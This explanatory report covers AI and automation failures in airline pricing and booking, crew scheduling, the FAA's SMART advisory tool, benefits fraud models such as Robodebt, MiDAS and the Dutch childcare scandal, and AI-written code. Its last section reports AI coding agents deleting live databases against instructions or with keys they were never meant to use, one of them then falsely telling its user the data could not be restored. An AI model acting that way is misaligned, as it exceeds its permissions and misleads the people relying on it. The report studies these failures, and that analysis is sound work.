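Airlines have used forecasts to set prices since long before the present wave of AI. In 1972 Kenneth Littlewood, an analyst at the British airline BOAC, published a rule for deciding whether to sell a seat cheaply now or keep it for a customer who may pay more later. The airline should sell at the low fare if

low fare ≥ high fare × P(enough high-fare demand to fill the seat)

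If an airline can sell a seat for $100 now or hold it for a customer who might pay $300 later, it should sell now only if the chance of getting $300 is one in three or less. Airlines estimate that chance by forecasting demand, and they use machine learning to make the forecasts. Delta told investors in July 2025 that AI was helping to set about 3% of its domestic fares and that the airline aimed to raise that share to 20% by the end of the year.

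A pricing error costs the airline or the customer money but does not stop a flight, whereas an error in forecasting no-shows can leave passengers without seats. Airlines sell more tickets than there are seats because some passengers never turn up. If a model predicts that 10% of passengers will miss a flight with 180 seats, the airline can sell 200 tickets. Suppose a storm then cancels the previous day's flights, and almost everyone who still holds a ticket is determined to travel. Only 2% stay away, so 196 people arrive. This is another case of distribution shift, and it leaves 16 people without seats on a day when later flights are also full.

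### AI agents that search and book

An AI agent can take a request such as "find me a cheap week in Lisbon in May", search for flights, enter the traveller's details and pay. It goes through the same early steps as a human customer but makes many more searches. A person might try ten combinations of dates before giving up, while an agent that checks three departure airports, three nearby destinations, five outbound dates and five return dates makes 225 searches.

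Suppose 100,000 people make ten searches each a day, or one million in total. If 2,000 of them switch to AI agents that make 225 searches each, the total rises by 43% to 1.43 million, with no change in the number of bookings. Each search can also take a lot of computation. A journey with four flights and 20 possible fares for each flight has 160,000 fare combinations, before the search engine checks which of them the rules allow.

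Search companies limit this load by reusing recent answers. These answers go out of date, so an agent may choose a fare that has sold out and have to search again. Retries can be worse than ordinary searches because software often sends them when a system is already slow. If every agent repeats a failed request three times, a system that was slightly overloaded receives up to four times its normal traffic. An airline can protect its departures by capping the number of requests from each source and by running search on separate computers from check-in and weight calculations. If these systems share a database, a surge in searches could delay departures by slowing check-in or weight calculations.

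Agents can also distort an airline's seat inventory. An agent that reserves seats on five flights while its user decides is holding four seats the user does not need. The pricing model may treat those reservations as real demand and raise fares, although that demand disappears when the agent releases the seats. This behaviour could do more damage during disruptions, when thousands of agents might respond to the same cancellation within seconds and compete for the same few seats. Passengers at the service desk who have no agent would then find no seats left.

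A reservation system does little to catch an agent's mistakes on behalf of the traveller. It verifies that a seat is available, that the required fields are complete and that the payment clears. It has no record of what the traveller asked for. An agent can book San José in Costa Rica for someone who meant San Jose in California, and the system will accept the booking as valid. The mistake becomes harder to fix at each later step:

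1. The agent misreads the request, or fills a gap in it with a guess.
2. The airline takes payment and issues a ticket under that fare's rules.
3. The traveller receives a confirmation and may not read it closely, especially if the agent has also written a summary that repeats the mistake.
4. At check-in, staff find that the name does not match the passport or that the traveller is at the wrong airport.

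A booking can be bad even if every detail is correct. For example, an AI agent may save $80 by buying two separate tickets with an hour between the flights. If the first flight is late and the traveller misses the second, the second airline generally owes them nothing, because its records show only that the passenger did not turn up. A person who approves the booking before payment can catch this only if the agent shows that there are two tickets and explains the consequence.

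### Chatbots and invented rules

The agent may also invent a rule, for example that the traveller can change the ticket free of charge. The traveller buys the ticket on that basis and learns the real rule when she tries to change the ticket. The best-known case of this kind is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, decided in February 2024.

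After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but it also linked to a page stating that the airline did not grant the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused.

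Air Canada argued that it was not liable for its chatbot's answers. The tribunal member rejected this argument, which he said amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site over another. He found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had not taken reasonable care to be accurate and Moffatt had lost money by relying on the chatbot's answer. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

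Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, although many people cite the case as an example of a language model hallucinating. The conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well have used scripted answers that someone had written badly or failed to update. The decision does not bind other courts, and its reasoning applies most directly to an airline's own chatbot. If an independent AI agent gives a traveller a false Air Canada rule, the airline has made no statement to her, and she may have to pursue the agent's supplier under whatever terms she accepted.

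### Rebuilding a schedule after a disruption

A mistake in one booking strands one traveller or one family. A mistake in crew assignment can stop an airline. Airlines plan crews' work weeks ahead as a set of duties, each of which is a sequence of flights that a crew can legally fly. When a storm cancels flights, recovery software has to choose new duties that cover the remaining flights at the lowest cost. In a simplified form, it finds the set of duties that makes

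Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ

as small as possible, subject to Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ = 1 for every flight *i*. Here cⱼ is the cost of duty *j*, xⱼ is 1 if the airline uses that duty and 0 if it does not, and aᵢⱼ is 1 if the duty includes flight *i*. The condition means that every flight has exactly one crew. The number of possible duties is enormous, and the software can only consider duties that start where the crews actually are.

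Southwest Airlines lost track of its crews after a severe winter storm hit much of the United States just before Christmas 2022, including Denver and Chicago, two of the airline's largest bases. Other airlines recovered within days, but Southwest cancelled about 16,900 flights between 21 and 31 December and disrupted the journeys of more than two million passengers, according to the US Department of Transportation, which fined it $140 million a year later.

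In Southwest's account, the crew-recovery software kept running but could not keep up with the number of last-minute cancellations. Each cancellation left pilots and flight attendants somewhere other than where the schedule had them. By the time the software produced a solution, further cancellations had made it obsolete. Schedulers had to rebuild assignments by hand, and crew members waited on the phone for hours to report their location. Some flights had an aircraft, passengers and willing crew in the same city, but nobody could match them up. Southwest eventually cut its schedule to about a third of normal for several days to get crews and aircraft back in position.

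A simple queue shows why the collapse was so sudden. Suppose schedulers can reassign 240 crews an hour. On an ordinary bad day, cancellations displace 200 crews an hour, and the schedulers keep up. If that number rises by 50%, to 300, the backlog grows by 60 an hour and reaches 600 crews after ten hours. Many of those crews run out of legal working time while they wait, which cancels more flights and displaces more crews. Cutting the schedule breaks this loop because it reduces the number of new crew changes.

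Southwest used conventional optimisation software, not a learned model. Delta's crew-tracking software also fell behind in July 2024, after a faulty security update disabled many of the airline's computers.

In such a crisis, a faster AI method might produce a usable plan before it goes out of date, and an automated phone line could collect crews' locations without making them wait for a scheduler. But a model trained on ordinary storms has few examples of a collapse to learn from, and a faster plan does not help if the crew locations are wrong. If a captain is listed in Denver but is actually in Baltimore, even a perfect optimiser will assign her a flight she cannot reach. The safest design would probably detect when too many locations are uncertain and advise managers to cut flights early, although wrong advice would be expensive.

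### The FAA's SMART tool

Airlines plan their own flights but share airspace and runways. When too many flights are heading for the same place, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, delays or reroutes some of them. On 21 September 2026 it began using an AI tool called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) for this work.

SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and the number of controllers on duty. It predicts where congestion will develop and recommends changes to departure times and routes, sometimes days in advance. The startup Air Space Intelligence developed it under a 12-year contract worth $875 million. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes SMART as part of a larger system, Flow Management Data and Services, which will replace the decades-old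 traffic-flow software at the FAA's national command centre.

According to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026), FAA specialists in Washington review SMART's output and send scheduling recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre passes them to the facilities responsible for the airspace, where local managers decide whether to act, so SMART is an advisory system. FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes SMART as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems and leaves controllers responsible for keeping aircraft apart. People relay its advice to controllers, and the advice does not pass through the radar-processing systems that put aircraft on their screens.

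The first flights were those using the three main airports around Washington. Daleo reported beforehand that the FAA would concentrate on airspace at 24,000 feet and above, where aircraft are cruising and are easier to reroute than they are near a runway. The FAA then added centres in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami, according to Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026). On 10 November the FAA announced it was extending SMART to all 22 of its en route centres, which control traffic between airports.

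The FAA credited SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights by then, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. The total saving was 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons over 50 days, with fewer than four flights rerouted a day. These results are encouraging but small, and they cover only reroutes that went ahead. To judge the tool's reliability, an outsider would also need to know how many recommendations managers rejected, how often the predicted congestion appeared, and whether rerouted flights delayed others. Traffic managers rerouted aircraft before SMART existed, so some of the 180 flights might have received a better route anyway.

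On 9 October more than two dozen members of Congress also asked for evidence about safety and urged the FAA to pause the Washington trial. They wrote that they had seen no reports on safety evaluation or testing, and had heard that frontline staff received notice of the rollout "mere days in advance or not at all" (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that they wanted an answer by 19 October.

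Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that the lawmakers also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards SMART had to meet before national use. If that evaluation started at launch, it would have run until 20 December, 40 days after the FAA announced the national extension. The announcement did not address the questions about testing and training. The FAA may have unpublished test results, but a staged rollout protects the public only if each stage must meet a standard before the next begins.

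House Democrats had separately asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the software. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) quotes their concern that it might "hallucinate safety-critical information". Public descriptions of SMART mostly concern prediction and scheduling, so it seems more likely to make a wrong forecast than to invent a fact. Officials and Air Space Intelligence denied any link between SMART and the nationwide ground stop of 13 November, which the government blamed on a faulty router. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reported that on 24 November House Democrats were still asking for details of testing, training and oversight.

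### How bad traffic advice could cause harm

A single bad recommendation from SMART is very unlikely to cause an accident. SMART cannot steer an aircraft, a controller who accepts a poor recommendation still has to keep aircraft apart, pilots carry reserve fuel, and airliners have their own collision-warning equipment. But a bad recommendation can cause delays and use up some of the spare capacity that keeps controllers' work manageable.

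Suppose an airport normally lands 40 aircraft an hour, and a storm will reduce this to 28. If SMART predicts 36 and managers let 36 flights an hour depart for the airport over three hours, it will receive 24 more aircraft than it can land in that time. If the flights take two hours, two hours' worth of traffic is already in the air when controllers discover the error from the first arrivals. They can stop later departures, but they have to slow, hold or divert the airborne flights. If SMART instead predicts 28 when the airport could land 36, the airport leaves 24 landing slots unused over three hours and passengers wait on the ground unnecessarily. This error may go unnoticed because arrivals run smoothly, as they would after a correct forecast.

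Rerouting flights can move a problem to a place less able to handle it. If the staffing data are one shift out of date, SMART may send six flights around a storm and into airspace that is short a controller. If 12 aircraft are already there, the six new ones raise the number of pairs that could in principle conflict from 66 to 153. Controllers do not watch every pair equally, since most are far apart, but their workload can still rise faster than the number of aircraft. Local managers are well placed to catch this mistake because they know who is at work, but they are much less able to question a forecast for an airport 1,000 miles away.

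The number of people who review a recommendation is also a poor measure of protection. Suppose the specialists in Washington, the command centre and the local managers would each catch half of all bad recommendations. If they judged independently, only one in eight would get through. But if all three rely on the same forecast, based on faulty weather data, the other two will probably miss whatever the first reviewer misses, and close to half could get through.

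The Department of Transportation says that staff have often had to consult numerous screens and spreadsheets because the data were in separate systems. Putting everything on one platform saves time and prevents some mistakes, but it also removes an unintended safeguard, because staff can notice when two systems show different data and ask why. The FAA intends airlines to plan from the same information. Before SMART, airlines used separate forecasts, which would have had different errors, whereas an error in the shared information could lead many airlines to make the same bad decision at the same time.

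SMART also runs in the cloud, so a lost connection could leave planners without it during a storm. They can return to the old traffic-flow software while it is still running. Once the FAA retires that software, they will need another fallback that can handle a schedule SMART may have packed more tightly than people would have.

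## AI in benefits, taxes and other public services

Faulty software can lead a benefits agency to wrongly refuse claims or demand money people never owed, and months can pass before anyone in charge notices. The agency's computers keep running, its letters go out on time, and each claimant sees only their own case. By contrast, an airline usually learns within minutes that its software has failed, because aircraft stop leaving.

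### From enquiry to appeal

Agencies in several countries have, between them, used or commissioned AI for every step of a benefits claim. Someone who loses their job, for example, asks what benefits they can get, applies and sends in documents. The agency checks whether they qualify and whether the claim looks fraudulent, then pays or refuses, and the person can appeal a refusal.

The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, uses an AI agent to answer calls. KFF Health News described a call by John McGing, a former SSA employee, who wanted to know how to prevent overpayments to his son that the government might later claw back. The agent gave stock answers to general questions until it malfunctioned and put him through to a person. McGing knew that the agent wasn't answering his question, but a caller with less experience might have accepted what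 it said.

Public agencies also use AI to sort and search documents. In January 2025 the Guardian reported that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was using AI to scan its incoming post for signs that a writer was vulnerable, so that staff could deal with those letters first. If the software misses those signs, the letter waits longer in the queue. The US Social Security Administration has a tool called IMAGEN that searches disability claimants' medical records for passages relevant to the decision. Examiners use it to avoid reading the whole file, so they may never see a passage it misses.

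The law sets the conditions for most benefits, so conventional software can handle much of the eligibility check. The US Social Security Administration also uses a predictive model to identify disability claims that are very likely to succeed, so staff can approve them sooner. This is one of the safer uses, because a strong claim that the model misses still goes through the ordinary process. Nevada chose a riskier use in 2024, when it hired Google to build a tool that reads the transcripts of unemployment appeal hearings and drafts rulings for a human referee to approve. Appeals are the last check for earlier mistakes, and the referee could miss one if the draft leaves out the claimant's best evidence.

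British officials match data, look for anomalies and build predictive models to check both tax returns and benefit claims, according to the National Audit Office's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error could save government billions*.

### Wrong answers from government chatbots

A wrong answer to an enquiry can stop someone from making a claim, and the agency will have no refusal on record. In October 2025 the Auditor General of Canada reported that Charlie, the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, had answered two of six tax questions correctly. Six questions are too few to give a reliable error rate. The auditors also rang the agency's call centres, where staff answered only 17% of general questions about personal tax accurately, so the chatbot was not clearly worse than the staff it was meant to relieve.

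The White House launched a chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026, promising "simple answers only from official government sources". Céline Gounder, a doctor and CBS News correspondent, asked it 37 health questions and got both right and wrong answers (Gounder, 2026, *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*). Restricting a chatbot to official pages should reduce made-up answers, but it does not help if the page is out of date or the chatbot picks a page about a different programme.

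The chatbot's answers also changed within days. It first contradicted President Trump's claim to have won the 2020 election, then stopped commenting on past elections, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). If an answer about benefits changed in the same way, claimants who had relied on the old one would struggle to prove what they had been told. Jake Moffatt could show the tribunal a screenshot of his conversation with Air Canada's chatbot, but few people think to take one, and a screenshot can't record a phone call.

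### How Britain scores requests for advances

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people with low incomes. New claimants wait several weeks for their first payment, so they can ask for an advance, which they later repay. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024–25. A machine-learning model scores each request for fraud risk. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) describes it as the only such model then in live service at scale.

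DWP trained the model on the outcomes of past requests. Requests the model scores as high-risk go to an employee, who decides whether to pay. The employee does not see the score, and DWP mixes in some low-risk requests so that staff cannot assume every case they see is suspicious. Requests that raise no concern go through automatically, usually on the same day. The model can therefore trigger a payment with almost no human involvement, but only an employee can refuse one.

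A wrong flag usually does limited harm. Among requests that the model flagged and an employee then approved, the median delay was one day. But some groups face these delays more often. The model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, although employees refused about the same proportion of flagged requests in both groups. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, but their flagged requests were only 0.58 times as likely to be refused. DWP judged the model fair enough to keep but said it would retrain it. In August 2026 a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain closed its own inquiry without further action (IMA, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026).

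These comparisons treat a flag as correct whenever the employee refuses payment, so a mistaken refusal counts as a success for the model. DWP also says the model finds fraud 2.9 times as effectively as a control sample. That figure means little without the rate of fraud among ordinary requests. If that rate is 1%, about 3% of flagged requests are fraudulent, and if it is 10%, 29% are. DWP's most senior official told Parliament that the department has no random checking programme that measures the rate precisely (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). Outsiders can't work out much more, because DWP withheld information from 17 fields of the model's public transparency record, according to *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026).

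### A worked example of false flags

Even an accurate model can accuse mostly innocent people when fraud is rare. Suppose 1% of an agency's 1,000,000 claimants commit fraud, and a model catches 90% of them while flagging 5% of the innocent. It catches 9,000 of the 10,000 fraudsters. It also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 innocent claimants, which makes 58,500 flags in all. The chance that a flagged person has committed fraud is

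9,000 ÷ 58,500 ≈ 15%

This is 15 times the rate in the whole population, so the model helps the agency decide whom to check. But if the agency treated each flag as a verdict, it would misjudge 85% of the people flagged.

Suppose the agency sends all 58,500 people a demand for repayment. If one in five of the 49,500 innocent people appeals, there will be 9,900 new appeals. The appeals staff can decide 250 cases a week and already receive 200, so clearing the new appeals at 50 a week would take 198 weeks, or almost four years. Doubling the staff would cut this to 33 weeks, but the agency would first have to recruit and train people, which would probably take experienced staff away from appeals.

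The other 39,600 innocent people do not appeal. Some pay because they assume the agency must be right, and others never open the letter. If none of the fraudsters appeal either, 83% of the agency's accusations will go unchallenged, and a manager could easily mistake that for accuracy. If engineers then retrain the model with every unchallenged accusation labelled as fraud, it will learn to repeat its mistakes.

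The agency can make the model stricter about what it flags, or have staff check each flagged case before sending a demand. In the table, the stricter model catches 60% of fraudsters and flags 1% of innocent people. For the staff check, the table optimistically assumes that staff clear nine in ten of the innocent people flagged by the original model and none of the fraudsters.

| What the agency does | Fraudsters caught | Innocent people accused | Extra appeals | Weeks to clear them |
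|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuses everyone flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 | 9,900 | 198 |
| Accuses everyone flagged by a stricter model | 6,000 | 9,900 | 1,980 | 40 |
| Has staff check each flag first | 9,000 | 4,950 | 990 | 20 |

Checking 58,500 cases at two hours each takes 117,000 hours, or about a year's work for 73 people. The checks also work only if staff are willing to disagree with the model, and experiments on officials who receive AI advice have given mixed results. An agency that bought the model to save on staff will be tempted to skip the checks, which shifts the burden of correcting errors to the appeals process and the people it has accused.

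### Why the errors stay hidden

In late November 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) suffered a cyber attack that had no known connection with AI. It detected the attack on a Thursday night and announced the next morning that it had taken some services offline and that regular payments would continue (DWP, 2026). According to Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026), the UK's 8.4 million Universal Credit claimants could not reach their online accounts, while about 2.5 million payments a day went ahead. Peters (2026) reported in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* that the accounts were back within a week, though with some interruptions.

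Wrong decisions take much longer to come to light, even when people make them. In fiscal year 2023, Social Security Administration (SSA) staff mishandled about 27,000 urgent payments, or 38% of the total. The public learned of this in April 2026, when the agency's inspector general published *Employees Did not Accurately Process 38 Percent of Critical Payments* (SSA OIG, 2026). Each error affected one person, and it took an audit to show how many there were.

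Automated software can repeat one mistake thousands of times before an audit finds it. If an agency measures performance by the debts it raises, it will record false debts as money saved, and a faulty program can appear to be doing unusually well. The claimant is often the only person who had evidence that a debt was false, and may have thrown it away years ago.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, was meant to recover overpaid benefits. It used simple arithmetic, with no machine learning. Software compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match, the agency asked the person to explain. When people did not reply or could not produce payslips, the software often divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight.

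Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the official inquiry, explained the flaw in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Averaging assumes stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for students and people without standard full-time jobs. A student might earn A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then claim benefits for the other half, when she earns nothing. Her annual income is A$19,500, so the software assigns her A$750 for every fortnight, including the 13 when she was on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, she appears to have been overpaid by A$300 in each of those fortnights. The software calculates a debt of A$3,900, although she reported her income correctly every time.

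According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from Australia's financial regulator, APRA, debts under the Robodebt scheme went back as far as 2010–11, so people had to find payslips from years earlier. In *Accountability and justice*, an Australian Senate committee put the illegitimate debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, to repay almost A$752 million.

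Departmental lawyers warned in 2014, before the Robodebt scheme began, that debts based on averaging alone would probably be unlawful. By the end of 2016, public criticism was intense. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members repeatedly rejected averaging. But each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the tribunal did not routinely publish such decisions, so other recipients and their lawyers could not use them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended publishing important rulings at this level and bringing them to senior officials' attention.

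The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. The correction came about three years after the first wave of public criticism and five years after the scheme began.

### Michigan's MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) accused unemployed people of fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. It also followed rules written by people and did not use machine learning. When an employer's records conflicted with a claimant's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer checked, and could treat a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. Like Robodebt, it spread earnings evenly over a period, in this case a quarter, so someone who had worked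 for only part of the quarter could appear to have been working while claiming benefits.

Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that records obtained by the Detroit Free Press pointed to a major fault in importing data into the $47 million system (MiDAS), so it often accused people based on incomplete information. MiDAS ran for nearly two years without active human oversight. Michigan could demand several times the disputed benefit as a penalty and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

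MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud from late 2013 to mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that a state review found 93% of the fraud findings it examined to be wrong. The review covered cases that the computer had decided alone, so the figure does not apply to all 53,633. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency then began reviewing about 28,000 other cases, in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The reviewed findings that involved staff were wrong less often than the fully automated ones, but still almost half the time.

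Appeals revealed that Michigan's automated unemployment claims system was wrongly accusing people of fraud. The state auditor found that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The auditor also found that the agency had failed in 2014 to give proper notice to the people it accused, so many could not appeal in time. This harmed them and delayed discovery of the problem, because fewer appeals reached a judge.

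Michigan ended fully automatic fraud findings in 2015, agreed to wider reforms in 2017 and paid a $20 million settlement in 2022. Bridge Michigan reports that the system flagged 40,000 people with valid claims and that the state awarded a $78 million contract to replace it. The pandemic brought a wave of real fraud, and many people went unpaid while they waited for a person to review their case. In December 2022 the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had not made payments in nearly 80% of them, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential.

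### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 to July 2020, the Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefit, used machine learning to score applications for it. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the system as a risk classification model that could change how it worked as it learned from experience. Officials then examined the claims with the highest scores.

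The Dutch tax authority's model for scoring benefit applications used about 20 criteria, including income, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office singled out low income households for extra fraud checks* (2021). The authority defended the use of income by pointing to a statistical link between income and wrongful applications. DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud* reported that 82.3% of the 1,000 highest scores went to households with incomes under €20,000. The link may well have been real, because poorer parents received larger benefits and had to estimate irregular earnings, which gave them more opportunities to make a mistake. But the model predicted incorrect applications, which the authority too often treated as fraudulent.

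Most of the harm came from what officials did after the model produced its score. They could reclaim a whole year's benefit because of a missing document or a small unpaid share of the childcare fees, which left some families owing tens of thousands of euros. They then refused affordable repayment plans to parents they had labelled as deliberate frauds. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) gives an estimate of 26,000 people wrongly treated in this way, a disproportionate number of whom had an immigrant background. It is not known how many of them the model selected, because officials also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency.

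Parents and their lawyers, members of parliament and journalists gradually uncovered the scandal. The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017, but the highest administrative court upheld the authority's strict approach to repayment until October 2019. The government resigned on 15 January 2021. Even then the algorithm attracted little attention, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. The state was still compensating families in 2025, twelve years after the model came into use.

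### The agencies' case for AI

Agencies say that AI can reduce delays and mistakes that already harm claimants. The Department for Work and Pensions and other public bodies overpaid an estimated £1.1 billion in benefits in 2025–26 through official error and underpaid £1.2 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). A fair test of an AI system would compare it with the staff it assists or replaces, but agencies seldom publish such a comparison.

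The evidence on speed is fairly good. Before DWP had its model and other data checks, every applicant for an advance had to attend a face-to-face appointment. Now only a small group is delayed, by one day, so most people are clearly better off. In the US, average hold times on SSA's main phone line fell from about 30 minutes in early 2025 to about seven by September, according to MyChesCo's *From 30 Minutes to 7*. The inspector general credited both new technology and staffing changes, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from AI.

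Averages can also hide long phone waits. The Social Security Administration (SSA) published an average wait of 13.3 minutes for June 2025, but callers who stayed on the line instead of asking for a callback waited an average of 64.5 minutes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). The inspector general found the published figures accurate, as SSA emphasised in *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security*. Neither figure measures whether callers got correct answers.

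Risk models can also find errors that people miss. In *Tax and Customs Administration books good results using risk models* (2019), the Netherlands Court of Audit examined a fairly simple model that chose which VAT refunds to check. The share of checked returns with errors rose from 17% to 34%. The same authority was wrongly treating parents as frauds, which suggests that what officials do with a flag matters at least as much as how well the model chooses.

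The financial case for DWP's model is weaker. It directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then refused. Schofield argued, plausibly, that DWP's controls as a whole had prevented much more fraud, but that is not evidence for the model. DWP's programme of reviews by staff saved an estimated £581 million by March 2025, according to Civil Service World's *Fraud and error*, though it needed about 6,000 people and covered 1.15 million claims. In 2024–25 the reviewers found 20% of claims incorrect, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), so four in five claimants went through a review that found nothing wrong.

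Preventing some of the remaining errors does not require AI. DWP overpaid an estimated £62 million in 2025–26 because it overlooked claimants' income from other benefits, which was already in its own records.

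## AI that writes, changes and repairs infrastructure software

AI can cause an outage in a system that contains no AI, because it writes code, works on live systems as an agent, and finds security flaws faster than staff can test the fixes. In November 2026, US officials and bank executives blamed hurried fixes for some of that month's outages, though the evidence was stronger for some of these outages than for others.

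### Code that AI writes

Suppose an electricity company asks a language model to rewrite the program that adds up readings from its smart meters. The new code counts a missing reading as zero. It passes every test because the test data have no gaps, and it works for five months. Then a storm cuts the radio link to 40,000 meters. The program records those homes as using no electricity, so the next day's demand forecast is too low.

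A human programmer could leave the same latent defect, but a company that uses AI can make many more changes, and its staff may understand each one less well. Tests offer less protection if the model also writes them, because a model that failed to handle missing readings in the program may also fail to test for them.

Studies of AI-written code disagree about its quality, partly because they measure different things. Veracode, which sells code-scanning software, gave more than 100 language models 80 programming tasks in 2025, and 45% of the resulting code failed its security tests. Veracode chose tasks in which programmers often make security mistakes, so the figure overstates the rate in ordinary work. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, compared 470 changes to open-source software that year. It found an average of 10.8 problems per change made with AI and 6.5 per change made without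 it. However, CodeRabbit counted the problems with its own tool and had to infer which changes involved AI.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, compared about 800 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that had not. The adopters wrote code much faster at first, but the gain faded within about two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30% and a measure of code complexity by about 41%, and both increases lasted. Complex code is harder to repair in an emergency, although neither measure counts actual failures.

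Google's DORA research programme came closer to measuring failures. Its 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology workers found that teams that used AI more released software faster but had less stable releases. A survey cannot show that AI caused the instability. Developers have also since replaced the models in all these studies, so the exact figures are out of date.

The most reassuring evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026), a study of 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted did not rise.

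If a firm's revert rate stays at 2% while its output doubles from 1,000 software changes a month to 2,000, the number of reverted changes also doubles, from 20 to 40. Airline passengers and bank customers are affected by the number of failures rather than the rate per change. Revert counts also miss some faults, because engineers often fix a bad change with another change and cannot revert a defect they have not yet found.

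### Agents with access to live systems

New code normally goes through tests and a review before it reaches production, the live system. An agent that can run commands there can skip both.

Replit sells an AI agent that builds software from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out the agent when it deleted his live database, even though he had told it to change nothing without his permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did.

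Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, make backups easier to restore, and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. Separation is a much stronger protection than Lemkin's instruction, because an agent without access to a live database cannot delete it, even if it misreads a request.

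In April 2026 a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was working on a test system and ran into a problem with its login details. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held both the live data and the recent backups. The deletion took nine seconds. Customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data and changed its system so that such deletions no longer took effect immediately.

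The agent was only one of several weak points, though a person who found a key in an unrelated file would probably have wondered what else it gave access to. PocketOS had created the key for a much smaller job, but it could also delete data. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation, and the backups were in the same place as the data they were meant to replace.

Amazon disputes that its AI coding agent, Kiro, was to blame for a disruption in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing unnamed employees, that engineers had let Kiro change part of the company's cloud service, and that it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, which led to a 13-hour interruption. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said that an engineer had broader permissions than intended, and that any developer tool, or a person typing commands,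 could have caused the same problem. It added that the event affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its regions in China. Afterwards, Amazon required a second person to review access to production.

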